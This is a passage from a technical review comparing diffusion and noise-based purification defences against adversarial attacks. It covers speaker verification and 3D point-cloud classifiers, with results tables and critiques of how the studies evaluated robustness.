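In earlier work, too, masking an attack with noise was easier than removing it. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, found that denoising the input cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 56%, while adding noise cut it to 5.2% and made the attack 25 times slower. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) found that a defender who knew nothing about the attack could weaken the perturbations but not eliminate them, while a well-informed defender could remove nearly all of them and restore the original speech.

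### Noise that a network chooses

If the added noise provides the robustness, a network might learn to choose better noise. The team's own defence, the positive-incentive noise predictor (PnP), is based on this idea. Its name comes from a theory in which noise $\varepsilon$ is "positive-incentive" if it makes a task $\mathcal{T}$ more predictable, meaning that the entropy $H(\mathcal{T}\mid\varepsilon)$ is lower than $H(\mathcal{T})$.

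PnP predicts a noise pattern for each recording and mixes it with fresh random noise:

$$0.7\,\frac{u(x)}{\|u(x)\|_2} + 0.71\,z,$$

where $u(x)$ is the output of a DiffWave-style network and $z$ is Gaussian. There are two versions. PnP-Gaussian adds the result to the recording as it is. PnP-Diff puts it in place of the random noise in the forward process, with the usual weights, and runs for one or two steps. Neither needs a denoiser.

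In training, the team attacks each recording $x$ to get $x^{\text{adv}}$, passes both through the predictor to get $\hat x$ and $\hat x^{\text{adv}}$, and asks a frozen verifier how similar each output is to the original voice. The network learns to minimise

$$\max\big(0,\, m - s(x,\hat x)\big) + \max\big(0,\, m - s(x,\hat x^{\text{adv}})\big)$$

plus a small penalty on the energy of the noise. Here $s$ is the similarity score and $m$ is a target, 0.9 for PnP-Diff, above which the network gets no further reward. The entropy theory plays little part in this, because the team couldn't compute the quantity it calls for and used the verifier's scores instead. In practice PnP is a form of adversarial training, applied to a small network in front of the verifier.

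The next table compares the defences on ECAPA-TDNN when the attacker ignores them. The attack is again 50-step MI-FGSM, and PESQ is measured on attacked recordings after cleaning. The real-time factor is processing time divided by the length of the recording. The last two rows add a denoiser after PnP-Diff, either AudioPure's or a DiffWave model that the team trained to remove PnP's noise.

| Defence | EER, no attack (%) | EER, attacked (%) | PESQ | Real-time factor |
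|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | 3.78 | – |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90 | 3.85 | 1.44 | 0.050 |
| Plain noise, 0.01 | 2.95 | 3.80 | 1.44 | 0.006 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 4.30 | 6.70 | 1.06 | 0.014 |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 1.75 | 4.45 | 1.61 | 0.014 |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 1.17 | 0.014 |
| PnP-Diff + AudioPure's denoiser | 1.80 | 4.35 | 1.62 | 0.091 |
| PnP-Diff + retrained denoiser | 2.35 | 5.45 | 3.59 | 0.017 |

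PnP-Diff's main advantage is on ordinary speech, where it adds half a point to the verifier's equal error rate (EER), while AudioPure and plain noise add about 1.7. Under attack, it is no better than plain noise in this test. Averaged over attacks of 10, 50 and 200 steps, the EERs of PnP-Diff, AudioPure and plain noise are within half a point of one another for each of the three kinds of white-box attack. PnP-Diff is more than three times as fast as AudioPure but slower than plain noise, which needs no neural network.

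Neural audio codecs did worse than any of these against the same attack. Their EERs ranged from 8.65% to 18.85%.

PnP has to be trained on adversarial examples, which were made with 50 steps of L2 PGD against ECAPA-TDNN. The main test uses the same verifier, and one of its three white-box attacks is the one from training. The noise also worked against the other attacks and on three other verifiers, where it cut the EER under MI-FGSM from 57–70% to 0.7–2.9%. Still, a defender must choose an attack and a verifier to train with, and would presumably have to train again for another task such as speech recognition. AudioPure and plain noise avoid both the choice and the retraining because they don't train on adversarial examples.

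The retrained denoiser is the only one here that clearly removes noise. It raises PESQ from 1.61 to 3.59, close to the score of the attacked recording before any defence. It also raises the EER under attack by a point, as one would expect if the noise had been masking the attack and denoising restored part of it.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

Bai's team then ran the same 50-step attack against each defence and the verifier together. They also tested the resulting recordings on the verifier without the defence. Both columns give the EER in per cent.

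| Defence under attack | With the defence | Same recordings, no defence |
|---|---|---|
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 9.35 | 2.70 |
| AudioPure, one step | 10.40 | 8.60 |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 11.15 | 14.60 |
| PnP-Diff + AudioPure's denoiser | 11.95 | 14.60 |
| PnP-Diff + retrained denoiser | 20.60 | 5.10 |
| Plain noise of 0.01 | 41.60 | 2.40 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 53.30 | 1.20 |

Plain noise, which had matched AudioPure until now, does four times worse. The recordings that defeat this defence have almost no effect on the undefended verifier, so adding noise evidently changes the verifier's weak points. That would explain why attacks on the undefended verifier fail once noise is added, and why noise protects much less against an attacker who accounts for it.

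Two-step PnP-Diff has the lowest EER, but its lead over AudioPure is one point, which is small for 4,000 trials. It also uses more noise, with a standard deviation of 0.035 after two steps compared with 0.01 after one, and the team did not run the adaptive attack against plain noise of 0.035. The low EER may therefore come more from the amount of noise than from the learned denoising. More noise alone isn't enough, however, since PnP-Gaussian distorts the speech far more and did worst. Part of PnP-Gaussian's noise is a fixed function of the recording, and an attacker who has the network may be able to control it.

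The 31-point gap between AudioPure and plain noise must come from the denoiser, because both add the same amount of random noise. The denoiser may make the system more robust by shrinking what is left of the attack. Or it may just be a deep network with erratic gradients, which lead the attacker in poor directions even though good ones exist.

Averaging gradients over many random runs (EOT) would help to separate the two, but the study reports no such averaging. The momentum in MI-FGSM has a slightly similar effect, because at the team's setting it adds up the gradients of all earlier steps. That may be enough for plain noise, whose gradients probably agree fairly well from one draw to the next, but not for a denoiser. The strongest evidence for real robustness comes from Wu and colleagues, who averaged over increasing numbers of runs on spoken digits and found that AudioPure's accuracy barely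 changed, though they used three steps on a much easier task.

Other evidence suggests that much of the gap would disappear under a better attack. At one step, AudioPure gives the verifier almost the same recording as adding noise alone. A recording that fools the verifier after plain noise is added should therefore usually fool it after AudioPure too, and an attacker could leave the denoiser out when computing gradients, as in BPDA. Bai's team doesn't report trying this.

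Their table may come close to comparing the two defenses on the same attacked recordings. The recordings made to attack PnP-Diff and those made to attack PnP-Diff with AudioPure's denoiser both give an EER of exactly 14.60% on the undefended verifier. The attack uses random noise, so two separate runs would be unlikely to match this closely, and the team may have used one set of recordings for both rows. If so, adding the denoiser left the EER about the same, at 11.95% compared with 11.15% without it. If the two sets were different, the denoiser still failed to help against an attack made for it.

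### What the same question looks like for images

Experiments on images have mostly found that the denoiser matters and the initial noise can be left out. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) reports that DiffPure became more robust without its forward process, which adds the noise. Liu and Wei found the same under a stricter test, in which the attacker knows every random draw. With 100 steps on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 23.7% for the full method and 34.9% for the reverse process alone.

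That strict test separates the two explanations. Liu and Wei split a random purifier's robustness into the part that remains when the draws are fixed, which they regard as genuine, and the part that exists only because the attacker doesn't know the draws. For the full method, fixing the draws lowered accuracy under PGD from 71.9% to 23.7%, so about two thirds of the apparent robustness depended on the attacker not knowing them.

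The genuine robustness depended on how strongly the purifier shrank differences between nearby images. At 100 steps, it shrank them by a factor of about four. At ten steps, the differences kept 55% of their size, and robust accuracy was 0.1%. None of these studies measured this shrinkage for speech, but a denoiser that leaves over 98% of the noise in place is unlikely to shrink the attack much. The image and speech results are therefore compatible, since a long reverse process can weaken an attack but a single step mostly can't.

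Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, attribute more of the robustness to the denoiser. When they reset the random seed so that DiffPure used the same noise every time, it still had 67% robust accuracy, compared with 88% for the random version. They may have overestimated the denoiser's contribution. They describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random part, but its reverse process also draws noise. Liu and colleagues found that a purifier of this kind keeps much of its robustness when the attacker knows only the initial noise. Lucas and colleagues also relied on DiffPure's published code, and its robustness was much lower in later evaluations with full gradients.

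Their other argument, which applies to both plain noise and AudioPure, is that a random defence gives an attacker a new chance with every attempt. If a verifier wrongly accepts a certain recording 10% of the time, an impostor who calls ten times with that recording has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of getting in. An EER measured with one attempt per trial doesn't include the effect of repeated attempts.

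### Larger attacks and less tolerant models

One step of noise is enough in these tests partly because the attacks are small. Their L-infinity budget is 30 in 16-bit units, or about 0.0009. That is less than half the smallest budget in the spoken-digit experiments, where one step stopped being enough as the budget grew.

More noise also lowers accuracy on ordinary speech, so a denoiser has the most to offer when the noise is strong. DiffWave did help in the certification tests on spoken digits, where the noise was about 50 times stronger. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems*, a 2021 comparison, found that noise followed by a vocoder was the most effective defence. Random noise alone restored speaker identification to about 97% accuracy under attacks too small to hear, while accuracy with the vocoder alone fell to 37%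 under one adaptive attack. However, adding enough noise to counter larger attacks on speaker verification badly reduced performance on ordinary speech.

Speech recognisers may need the denoiser more than speaker verifiers do. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), a recogniser needed either extra training on noise or a speech enhancer, applied after the noise was added, to stay accurate. An enhancer built for everyday sounds did worse than a simpler filter, and the researchers suggested that a denoiser trained on Gaussian noise might work better. Diffusion models are denoisers trained on Gaussian noise.

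Newer recognisers are more tolerant of added noise. Bai's team transcribed cleaned recordings with a large version of Whisper. On unattacked audiobook speech, the word error rate was 3.20% after either plain noise or AudioPure. It was 4.83% after PnP-Diff with the retrained denoiser, although those recordings sounded much cleaner. On attacked VoxCeleb recordings, the retrained denoiser had the lowest error rate, at 5.80%, compared with 8.49% for plain noise and 8.64% for AudioPure.

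## How does purification work on 3D point clouds?

A diffusion purifier for 3D point clouds adds random noise to the position of every point, then moves each point back towards the surface of a plausible object. With PointDP, Sun and colleagues' purifier of this kind, classifiers correctly classified about three quarters of test objects under attacks that reduce most undefended classifiers to zero accuracy. PointDP lowered accuracy on unattacked objects by about five percentage points.

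### Shifting, adding and dropping points

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018) explain in *DUP-Net* that attackers often shift points with the Carlini–Wagner attack. It looks for the smallest change that fools the model, whereas PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed size limit.

Adding points is harder because a new point could go anywhere in space, so attackers choose starting positions and then shift the new points using the same kind of optimisation.

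The point-deletion attack exploits the way PointNet pools its features. For each feature, PointNet keeps only the largest value over all points, so a small "critical" subset of points, usually spread along the object's skeleton, determines its output. The attack estimates each point's importance from how the classifier's error changes with the point's distance from the centre of the cloud, then deletes the most important points and repeats.

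Where an attack moves the points affects how hard it is to defend against. *IF-Defense* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes points that leave the surface from points that slide along it. Points that leave the surface are easy to spot. Points that slide along it leave the shape intact but crowd together in some places and thin out in others, which can be enough to fool a classifier. Other attacks remove a whole part of the object or deform it, so the defender has to guess the original shape.

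Sun and colleagues tested six undefended classifiers on ModelNet40. Most attacks that shifted points cut accuracy to 0%. Accuracy was between 33% and 73% after attacks that deleted 200 of the 1,024 points, and between 7% and 49% after attacks that added points.

### Cleaning a cloud without a diffusion model

DUP-Net first removes outliers. It measures the average distance $d_i$ from each point to its nearest neighbours and keeps the point only if

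$$d_i < \bar d + \alpha\,\sigma,$$

where $\bar d$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the whole cloud and $\alpha$ sets how strict the filter is. A second network then adds points to make the cloud dense again. Against a PointNet classifier, DUP-Net undid 83.8% of shifting attacks, 50.0% of adding attacks and only 9.0% of attacks that dropped 200 points.

Zhou and colleagues considered the filter's lack of a usable gradient an advantage, but this is a standard cause of gradient obfuscation. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020), an earlier study also led by PointDP's first author, describes attacks designed against DUP-Net that succeeded every time. The network that adds points is differentiable, so the attacker can compute gradients through it, and it is itself sensitive to small shifts.

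IF-Defense uses a learned model of clean shapes, which makes it the closest forerunner of PointDP. It works in three stages:

1. It removes outliers with the same filter as DUP-Net.
2. A network that Wu and colleagues trained on clean objects reads the remaining points and estimates, for any location in space, the probability that the location is inside the object. The surface lies where this probability crosses a threshold.
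3. Over 200 rounds of optimisation, it moves the points towards that surface and pushes each one away from its five nearest neighbours, so that they spread out evenly.

A simpler version built a mesh from the estimated surface and sampled new points from it. For one chair, the mesh left out the legs, and PointNet classified the result as a monitor. Moving the existing points works better in this case because points in a part the network missed stay where they are.

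The table shows PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 in per cent, as measured by Wu and colleagues. The kNN attack penalises gaps between neighbouring points, so it mostly moves points along the surface. The last row shows one of two versions of IF-Defense, which use different surface networks.

| Defence | No attack | Points shifted | kNN attack | 200 points dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 40.2 |
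| Outlier removal | 87.9 | 82.8 | 76.6 | 42.6 |
| DUP-Net | 87.8 | 84.6 | 80.3 | 46.9 |
| IF-Defense | 87.6 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 64.6 |

Outlier removal alone provides most of the protection against shifted points, because attacks that minimise the size of the change still leave some points off the surface. It barely helps against dropped points. IF-Defense does help against them, probably because its network has learned what whole objects look like and the points can spread into the gap.

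Purifying a point cloud can also make the classifier less accurate. In the same study, the accuracy of DGCNN, a classifier that compares each point with its neighbours, fell from 91.5% to 53.5% on clean objects when DUP-Net processed them first. This is probably because DGCNN was trained on clouds of 1,024 points and DUP-Net produces denser ones.

LPC is a complete classifier, so it can't be placed in front of another one. *Robust Structured Declarative Classifiers for 3D Point Clouds* (2022) describes how it projects the points onto a regular lattice and converts the result into images for an ordinary image network. The projection is intended to obfuscate gradients so that they send attackers in the wrong directions. *Robust 3D Point Clouds Classification based on Declarative Defenders* (2024) adds three other ways to turn a point cloud into images, including a simpler projection.

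### PointDP step by step

PointDP follows DiffPure but uses the point-cloud generator that Luo and Hu (2021), in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models for 3D Point Cloud Generation*, designed.

1. It receives 1,024 points sampled from the object's surface and scaled to fit a cube of side 2, so that every coordinate lies between −1 and 1.
2. An encoder reads this cloud and summarises it as a list of numbers, the shape code $z$.
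3. The forward process adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate for 10 of the model's 200 steps.
4. The reverse process removes the noise in 10 steps, and the network receives $z$ at each of them.
5. The unchanged classifier reads the cleaned cloud.

Sun and colleagues chose 10 steps by experiment. The encoder and the denoising network learn together, and neither needs class labels or adversarial examples.

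### Why the denoiser needs a shape code

The texture in a patch of fur or brick helps an image denoiser predict the nearby pixels. A noisy point without texture is only three coordinates, and the same coordinates could belong to a table top, a wing or the side of a bathtub.

The design of Luo and Hu's model makes the problem worse. They treat the points of a cloud as particles that drift independently, and the reverse process also handles each point separately:

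$$p_\theta\big(x_i^{(t-1)} \mid x_i^{(t)}, z\big) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_i^{(t)}, t, z),\; \beta_t I\big).$$

Here $x_i^{(t)}$ is the position of point $i$ at step $t$, and $\mu_\theta$ is the network's estimate of where the point should go next. The other points don't appear in the formula, so the network gets information about them only through $z$. Without $z$, it could at best pull each point towards an average of all the shapes it was trained on. The order of the points doesn't matter, because the encoder is a PointNet and the denoiser treats every point alike.

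*Ada3Diff* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) purifies point clouds without the code, using an unconditional diffusion model whose network processes the cloud as a whole. So purifying point clouds doesn't strictly require a condition, and Sun and colleagues needed one because of the generator they picked.

The shape code also gives the attacker a second target. The encoder reads the cloud before the forward process adds any noise, so the attacker's change reaches the denoiser undiluted at every step. The theorem that the divergence between clean and attacked inputs shrinks doesn't cover this route, because it applies only to inputs that have passed through the forward process. PointNet classifiers are also easy to fool, and there is little reason to expect a PointNet encoder to be more robust.

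The code carries a lot of information about the object. Luo and Hu trained their encoder on ShapeNet, another collection of computer-designed objects, and then fitted a linear classifier to the codes of ModelNet40 objects. The classifier found the right category for 87.6% of them. An attacker who can control the code can therefore change much of what identifies the object.

Using ten steps probably limits the damage a wrong code can do. The denoiser removes only a little noise, so the code can misplace each point by roughly the amount of noise that PointDP added, which isn't enough to turn a chair into an aeroplane. A purifier that ran for 100 steps would depend on the code much more. Sun and colleagues tried attacks that push the code as far as possible from its clean value, but attacks on the whole chain did more harm.

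### How much noise ten steps add

Luo and Hu's published code raises $\beta$ in equal increments to 0.05 at step 200. *DiffPMAE* (2023), which describes a later point-cloud model with the same number of steps and the same final value, starts $\beta$ at 0.0001. With that starting value,

$$1-\bar\alpha_{10} = 1-\prod_{n=1}^{10}(1-\beta_n) \approx 0.0122, \qquad \sqrt{0.0122} \approx 0.11 .$$

The main L-infinity budget in the PointDP experiments is 0.05, so the noise on a typical coordinate is about 2.2 times the largest change the attacker can make to it. This ratio is lower than for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 or for AudioPure.

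The comparison over the whole input is also less favourable. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, by coincidence the same number of values as a CIFAR-10 picture. An attacker who moves all of them by 0.05 makes a change with an L2 size of

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 2.77,$$

or 25 standard deviations of the noise, compared with about ten for the other two purifiers. The noise therefore hides the attack even less here.

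The separate L2 budget is 1.25, or 11 standard deviations. It allows a smaller total change than the L-infinity budget, but the attacker can distribute that change unevenly across points, for example by moving 100 points by 0.125 each or a single point by more than half the width of the cube.

These figures assume that PointDP adds noise in the cube's coordinates. Luo and Hu instead scaled their shapes to unit variance, and coordinates inside the cube vary less than that. If Sun and colleagues did the same before adding noise, the noise would be smaller than 0.11 in the cube's units, and the ratios would be worse for the defender.

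The noise is still large compared with the detail in the cloud. If 1,024 points are spread evenly over a sphere that just fits inside the cube, neighbouring points are about 0.12 apart. Noise of 0.11 along each axis typically moves a point by 0.19, which is farther than its nearest neighbour, and blurs chair legs and lamp stands thinner than 0.19. A classifier trained on clean clouds would struggle with such input. Zhou and colleagues left plain Gaussian noise out of their comparisons because it lowers accuracy on clean objects. Denoising therefore probably matters more here than in speaker verification, but Sun and colleagues didn't test the noise alone, so this hasn't been measured directly.

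PointDP also uses DiffPure's continuous-time version of the process. For this schedule, the usual conversion to continuous time adds about 10% more noise power than the discrete steps. That mismatch is smaller than the one Wu's team corrected in AudioPure, but it may account for a small part of the lost accuracy.

### Results on ModelNet40

Sun and colleagues tested PointDP with six classifiers: PointNet, DGCNN, PointNet++ (which also compares each point with its neighbours), PCT (a transformer), and the more recent CurveNet and PointMLP. The PGD attacks took 200 steps within budgets of 0.05 (L-infinity) and 1.25 (L2). The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last two columns show accuracy after the attacker deleted 200 points.

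| Classifier | Clean, no purifier | Clean, PointDP | L-infinity PGD, PointDP | L2 PGD, PointDP | 200 dropped, no purifier | 200 dropped, PointDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90.1 | 86.8 | 78.1 | 80.1 | 33.3 | 68.9 |
| PointNet++ | 92.8 | 87.9 | 80.6 | 75.0 | 69.8 | 74.1 |
| DGCNN | 92.5 | 86.9 | 80.3 | 74.6 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| PCT | 92.8 | 87.0 | 77.2 | 72.0 | 53.0 | 76.3 |
| CurveNet | 93.2 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 76.8 |
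| PointMLP | 93.5 | 88.2 | 79.8 | 76.4 | 71.1 | 77.4 |

Sun and colleagues report that purification with PointDP lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 points on average. The loss is smallest for PointNet, at 3.3 points, and between 4.9 and 5.8 for the other classifiers. PointMLP's lead over PointNet shrinks from 3.4 points without purification to 1.4 with it. The newer classifiers probably owe their lead to fine local detail, and the purifier blurs some of it.

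Accuracy under attack varies little between classifiers or kinds of attack, ranging in the full results from 68.9% for PointNet with points dropped to 86.3% for CurveNet with points added. Sun and colleagues report an average of 75.9%, which matches the mean over PGD and AdvPC (an attack made to transfer between classifiers) under both budgets. The mean over all nine attacks in their main comparison is 78.4%.

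PointDP can't create points, yet it raised average accuracy across the six classifiers from 61% to 75% on clouds with dropped points. The reverse process may let points near a hole spread into it, helped by a shape code that describes the whole object. The gain is largest for PointNet, which depends most on a few critical points, and only about four percentage points for PointNet++ and CurveNet.

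None of these attacks took the defence into account. Sun and colleagues also attacked the complete system, which lowered accuracy only slightly further, but they ran the compute-intensive adaptive and black-box attacks on just 128 objects.

### Comparison with IF-Defense and LPC

Earlier tests of IF-Defense and LPC mostly used attacks that minimise the size of the change to the point cloud. Sun and colleagues instead ran PGD and AdvPC with the full perturbation budget. IF-Defense's accuracy on PointNet was between 63% and 74%, compared with 86% in its original test with shifted points. On CurveNet, its accuracy fell as low as 45%.

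On average across the six classifiers, PointDP was 40.3 percentage points more accurate than LPC and 12.6 points more accurate than the mean of IF-Defense's two versions. Its lead over the better version averaged 10.6 points, but it was only three or four points on PointNet and PointNet++, compared with 11 to 16 on the other four.

Sun and colleagues point out that these were "not strict adaptive attacks" on either rival, because the attacker still targeted the classifier itself. The rivals' real robustness is probably lower. When Zhang and colleagues attacked IF-Defense with approximate gradients (BPDA), its accuracy fell to 32.0%. IF-Defense also uses the outlier filter that adaptive attacks had already beaten in DUP-Net.

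Sun and colleagues probably made a mistake in their table when they listed IF-Defense's accuracy on clean objects as 90% to 93.5%, higher than PointDP's. For one version of IF-Defense, the clean accuracies of all six classifiers match the undefended accuracies to the decimal, and for the other they differ by at most 0.1. Sun and colleagues may have listed the undefended accuracies instead. Wu and colleagues found that the optimised versions of IF-Defense lowered clean accuracy by one to three points for most classifiers.

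In *PCLD*, Gülşen, Cengiz and colleagues (2024) reran both defences on five of the classifiers. IF-Defense had a clean accuracy of 86% to 89%, about a point below PointDP on average. But under PGD it did better than PointDP in eight of ten tests, even though they had tuned PointDP's number of steps separately for each attack. For PointNet under an L2 attack, accuracy was 34% with PointDP and 78% with IF-Defense. They don't give their attack budgets, so these results may not be comparable with the earlier ones, but PointDP's lead over IF-Defense evidently depends on the setup.

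### Why adversarial training looked stronger than it was

Adversarial training is the usual benchmark for a purifier, but Sun and colleagues found that much of its apparent success on point clouds came from gradient obfuscation. They trained three classifiers on L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.05, then attacked them with and without gradients. SPSA and Nattack are the attacks that don't compute gradients. SPSA tries small random changes and infers a direction from how the scores respond, while Nattack searches for a distribution of changes that fool the model. Accuracy is in per cent.

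| Attack | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| PGD (gradients) | 52.1 | 67.4 | 51.3 |
| AutoAttack (gradients) | 40.5 | 56.4 | 47.2 |
| SPSA (scores only) | 56.7 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Nattack (scores only) | 55.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 |

DGCNN kept 67.4% under PGD and 5.4% under Nattack, a clear warning sign of gradient obfuscation.

Sun and colleagues blame the nearest-neighbour layers. DGCNN and PCT find the $k$ points closest to each point and combine their features. They do this by sorting the distances and keeping the positions of the smallest ones, a step with no useful derivative. A tiny shift leaves the neighbours unchanged, but a slightly larger one swaps a neighbour and makes the output jump. The gradient only describes the output while every neighbour stays the same, but the damage may come from changing them. SPSA and Nattack can find these jumps because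 they try random changes large enough to cross them.

PointNet serves as a control because it has no nearest-neighbour layer. Gradient attacks damaged it more than black-box attacks did, as expected. Training on PGD examples may have made the problem worse in the other two models, because it rewards a model equally for resisting those examples and for making PGD's gradients useless.

Other classifiers, such as PointNet++ and CurveNet, are hard to train adversarially for a different reason. They sample a random subset of anchor points on each run. Training doesn't converge if the random seed changes, and the model overfits to the seed if it stays fixed.

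The same layers complicate PointDP's results, because five of the six classifiers it was tested with search for neighbours or sample anchor points. Undefended DGCNN kept 64% accuracy under the L2 attack, while most of the others fell to about zero. Sun and colleagues credit DGCNN's design, which they say discards outlying points, but their finding about nearest neighbours suggests that the attack may have failed. When Gülşen and colleagues re-ran the test, undefended DGCNN kept 2% under L2 PGD. PointDP's best average over the nine attacks, 79.9%, was also with DGCNN, and some of that may come from bad gradients in the classifier. The purified system held up better than the adversarially trained one, since SPSA and Nattack left it with 74% to 75% on DGCNN within the same L-infinity budget. Its randomness also makes those attacks harder, because the scores they rely on change from run to run.

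## Have later point-cloud purifiers done better?

Later purifiers have done slightly better on the few tests that allow a comparison. Of the teams whose purifiers are described below, only PCLD's also tested PointDP, and PCLD's median gain over PointDP was 1.3 percentage points. The other teams chose their own attacks, budgets and data, and most attacked only the classifier.

### Purifying inside the network

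A point-cloud classifier computes a list of numbers for each point, and every layer replaces that list with a new one. Gülşen and colleagues assume that an attacked cloud drifts farther from its clean version at each layer, so that a small remnant at the input can become a large error by the end. PCLD therefore purifies the features inside the classifier as well as the cloud. With $z^{(0)}$ for the input cloud and $f^{(i)}$ for layer $i$,

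$$z^{(i+1)} = f^{(i)}\big(P_i(z^{(i)})\big),$$

where $P_i$ adds noise to the features for a chosen number of steps and then removes it. Each $P_i$ is a separate diffusion model, trained on that layer's features and guided by a code computed from them, much as PointDP uses a shape code. DGCNN, PCT and CurveNet need five such models each, and PointNet and PointNet++ need four.

PCLD leaves the classifier unchanged, but its purifiers work only with that classifier, because another network computes different features. It therefore lacks one of the main attractions of purification, that the same purifier can protect different classifiers.

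The tests on ModelNet40 covered five classifiers and six attacks: added points, dropped points, Carlini–Wagner, kNN, and PGD under L-infinity and L2 limits. PCLD beat PointDP in 26 of the 30 pairings, usually by very little. It won by more than ten percentage points in three pairings, all under PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | L-infinity: PointDP | PCLD | IF-Defense | L2: PointDP | PCLD | IF-Defense |
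|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 70.4 | 72.1 | 79.4 | 33.7 | 51.9 | 78.3 |
| PointNet++ | 67.8 | 68.0 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 83.7 |
| DGCNN | 75.1 | 76.1 | 71.4 | 77.4 | 79.4 | 81.9 |
| PCT | 55.6 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 62.0 | 73.7 | 81.0 |
| CurveNet | 77.7 | 78.7 | 66.4 | 74.9 | 76.9 | 80.4 |

IF-Defense still beat PCLD in eight of these ten tests.

Even the small gains over PointDP are doubtful, because Gülşen and colleagues tuned the number of diffusion steps separately for each classifier and attack. PointDP has one number to tune and PCLD has up to five, so the search alone could produce a lead of about one percentage point. A real defender also can't choose a setting for each attack, and PointDP's best setting ranged from 0 to 95 steps. For dropped points on PointNet++ and CurveNet, the best setting was zero, so the accuracy listed for PointDP is that of the undefended classifier.

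The attacks used the classifier's gradients and ignored the purifiers.

### Choosing the noise from the shape of the surface

Ada3Diff uses a property that most clean clouds share. Because the points lie on a surface, each one is close to a flat plane through its neighbours, and an attack that scatters points breaks this pattern. Zhang and colleagues take each point $x_i$ with its ten nearest neighbours, fit the best plane through their centre $c_i$, and measure how far the point lies from it. With $n_i$ for the direction perpendicular to the plane, the distortion of the whole cloud is

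$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|(x_i - c_i)\cdot n_i\big| .$$

They compute $E$ for every clean object in the data set and split the values into four equal groups. A new cloud that falls in the lowest group gets a quarter of the maximum noise steps, and one in the highest group gets the maximum, which is 20 by default. In each of four rounds, the system estimates the distortion, adds noise and denoises. The split means that a quarter of the clean objects start with the full 20 steps, because a curved or thin object has a high $E$ even when unaltered.

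Zhang and colleagues tested Ada3Diff with an L-infinity budget of 0.18. Their main comparison used CurveNet and included "DiffPure-3D", which is Ada3Diff with a fixed number of steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The AOF and AdvPC attacks are built to transfer between classifiers, and they distort the cloud most.

| Purifier | Clean | PGD | AdvPC | AOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Defense | 86.7 | 83.7 | 62.3 | 47.3 |
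| Fixed, 20 steps | 86.4 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 83.6 |
| Ada3Diff, up to 20 steps | 88.4 | 87.6 | 85.9 | 85.4 |
| Fixed, 10 steps | 89.1 | 88.5 | 86.4 | 85.6 |
| Ada3Diff, up to 10 steps | 89.7 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 85.7 |

Diffusion helps a great deal under strong distortion, where Ada3Diff beats IF-Defense by up to 38 points. Choosing the amount of noise for each cloud helps much less. With a maximum of ten steps, this choice makes almost no difference under attack, and a fixed ten steps beats the default Ada3Diff in every column. Zhang and colleagues chose a maximum of 20 to resist attackers who know about the defence.

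They did run one such attack, using approximate gradients (BPDA) and 100 PGD steps. Accuracy fell to 72.8%, about 15 points lower than under ordinary PGD. They acknowledge that this is "not the optimal adaptive attack".

Neither Ada3Diff nor the fixed version recovers dropped points well. After an attack deleted 200 points, CurveNet scored 78.1% with Ada3Diff and 75.2% with no defence. Purification is also slow. On an older high-end graphics card, it took 0.68 seconds per object for five steps and 2.8 seconds for 20, plus 0.2 seconds for the distortion estimate.

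### Attacks that keep to the surface

An attacker who slides points along the surface barely changes $E$, so Ada3Diff may add too little noise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, tested this kind of attack with five recent methods designed to be hard to see. These include SI-ADV, which moves each point within the plane tangent to the surface there, and HiT-ADV, which hides its changes in strongly curved regions.

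Ada3Diff's accuracy varied widely. On ModelNet40, it was 88.6% with CurveNet under the Eidos attack but only 51.1% with PointNet under SI-ADV, where simply deleting outlying points gave 63.1%. Li and colleagues suspect that the distortion estimate misjudges subtle attacks, which fits how $E$ works. But the original code wasn't available, so they had to write their own version of Ada3Diff, and errors in it could also explain some of the poor results.

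Their own defence, PWaveP, needs no training. It treats the coordinates as signals on a graph that links each point to its neighbours. The reasoning is that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed should prefer high frequencies, because a change that varies rapidly from one point to the next alters the overall shape less than a slowly varying change of the same size. PWaveP ranks the points by how strongly their high-frequency components affect the classifier and by how unusual their spacing is. It deletes the top 1% and removes the most suspicious frequency band from the next 9%. It beat Ada3Diff in 34 of 40 combinations of classifier, attack and data set, and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

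The frequency argument has a gap because PWaveP was not tested against AOF, an attack that deliberately changes the low frequencies. Ada3Diff was tested against AOF and kept 85.4% accuracy. The two defences therefore did well against nearly opposite attacks. Li and colleagues call their setting white-box, but the attacks targeted only the classifier.

Their measurements also show that restoring the shape doesn't guarantee the right label. After the SI-ADV attack on PointNet, the average Chamfer distance to the clean cloud was almost the same with Ada3Diff (0.00053) and PWaveP (0.00054), but accuracy was 51.1% with Ada3Diff and 75.5% with PWaveP.

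### Faster cleaning, and real scans

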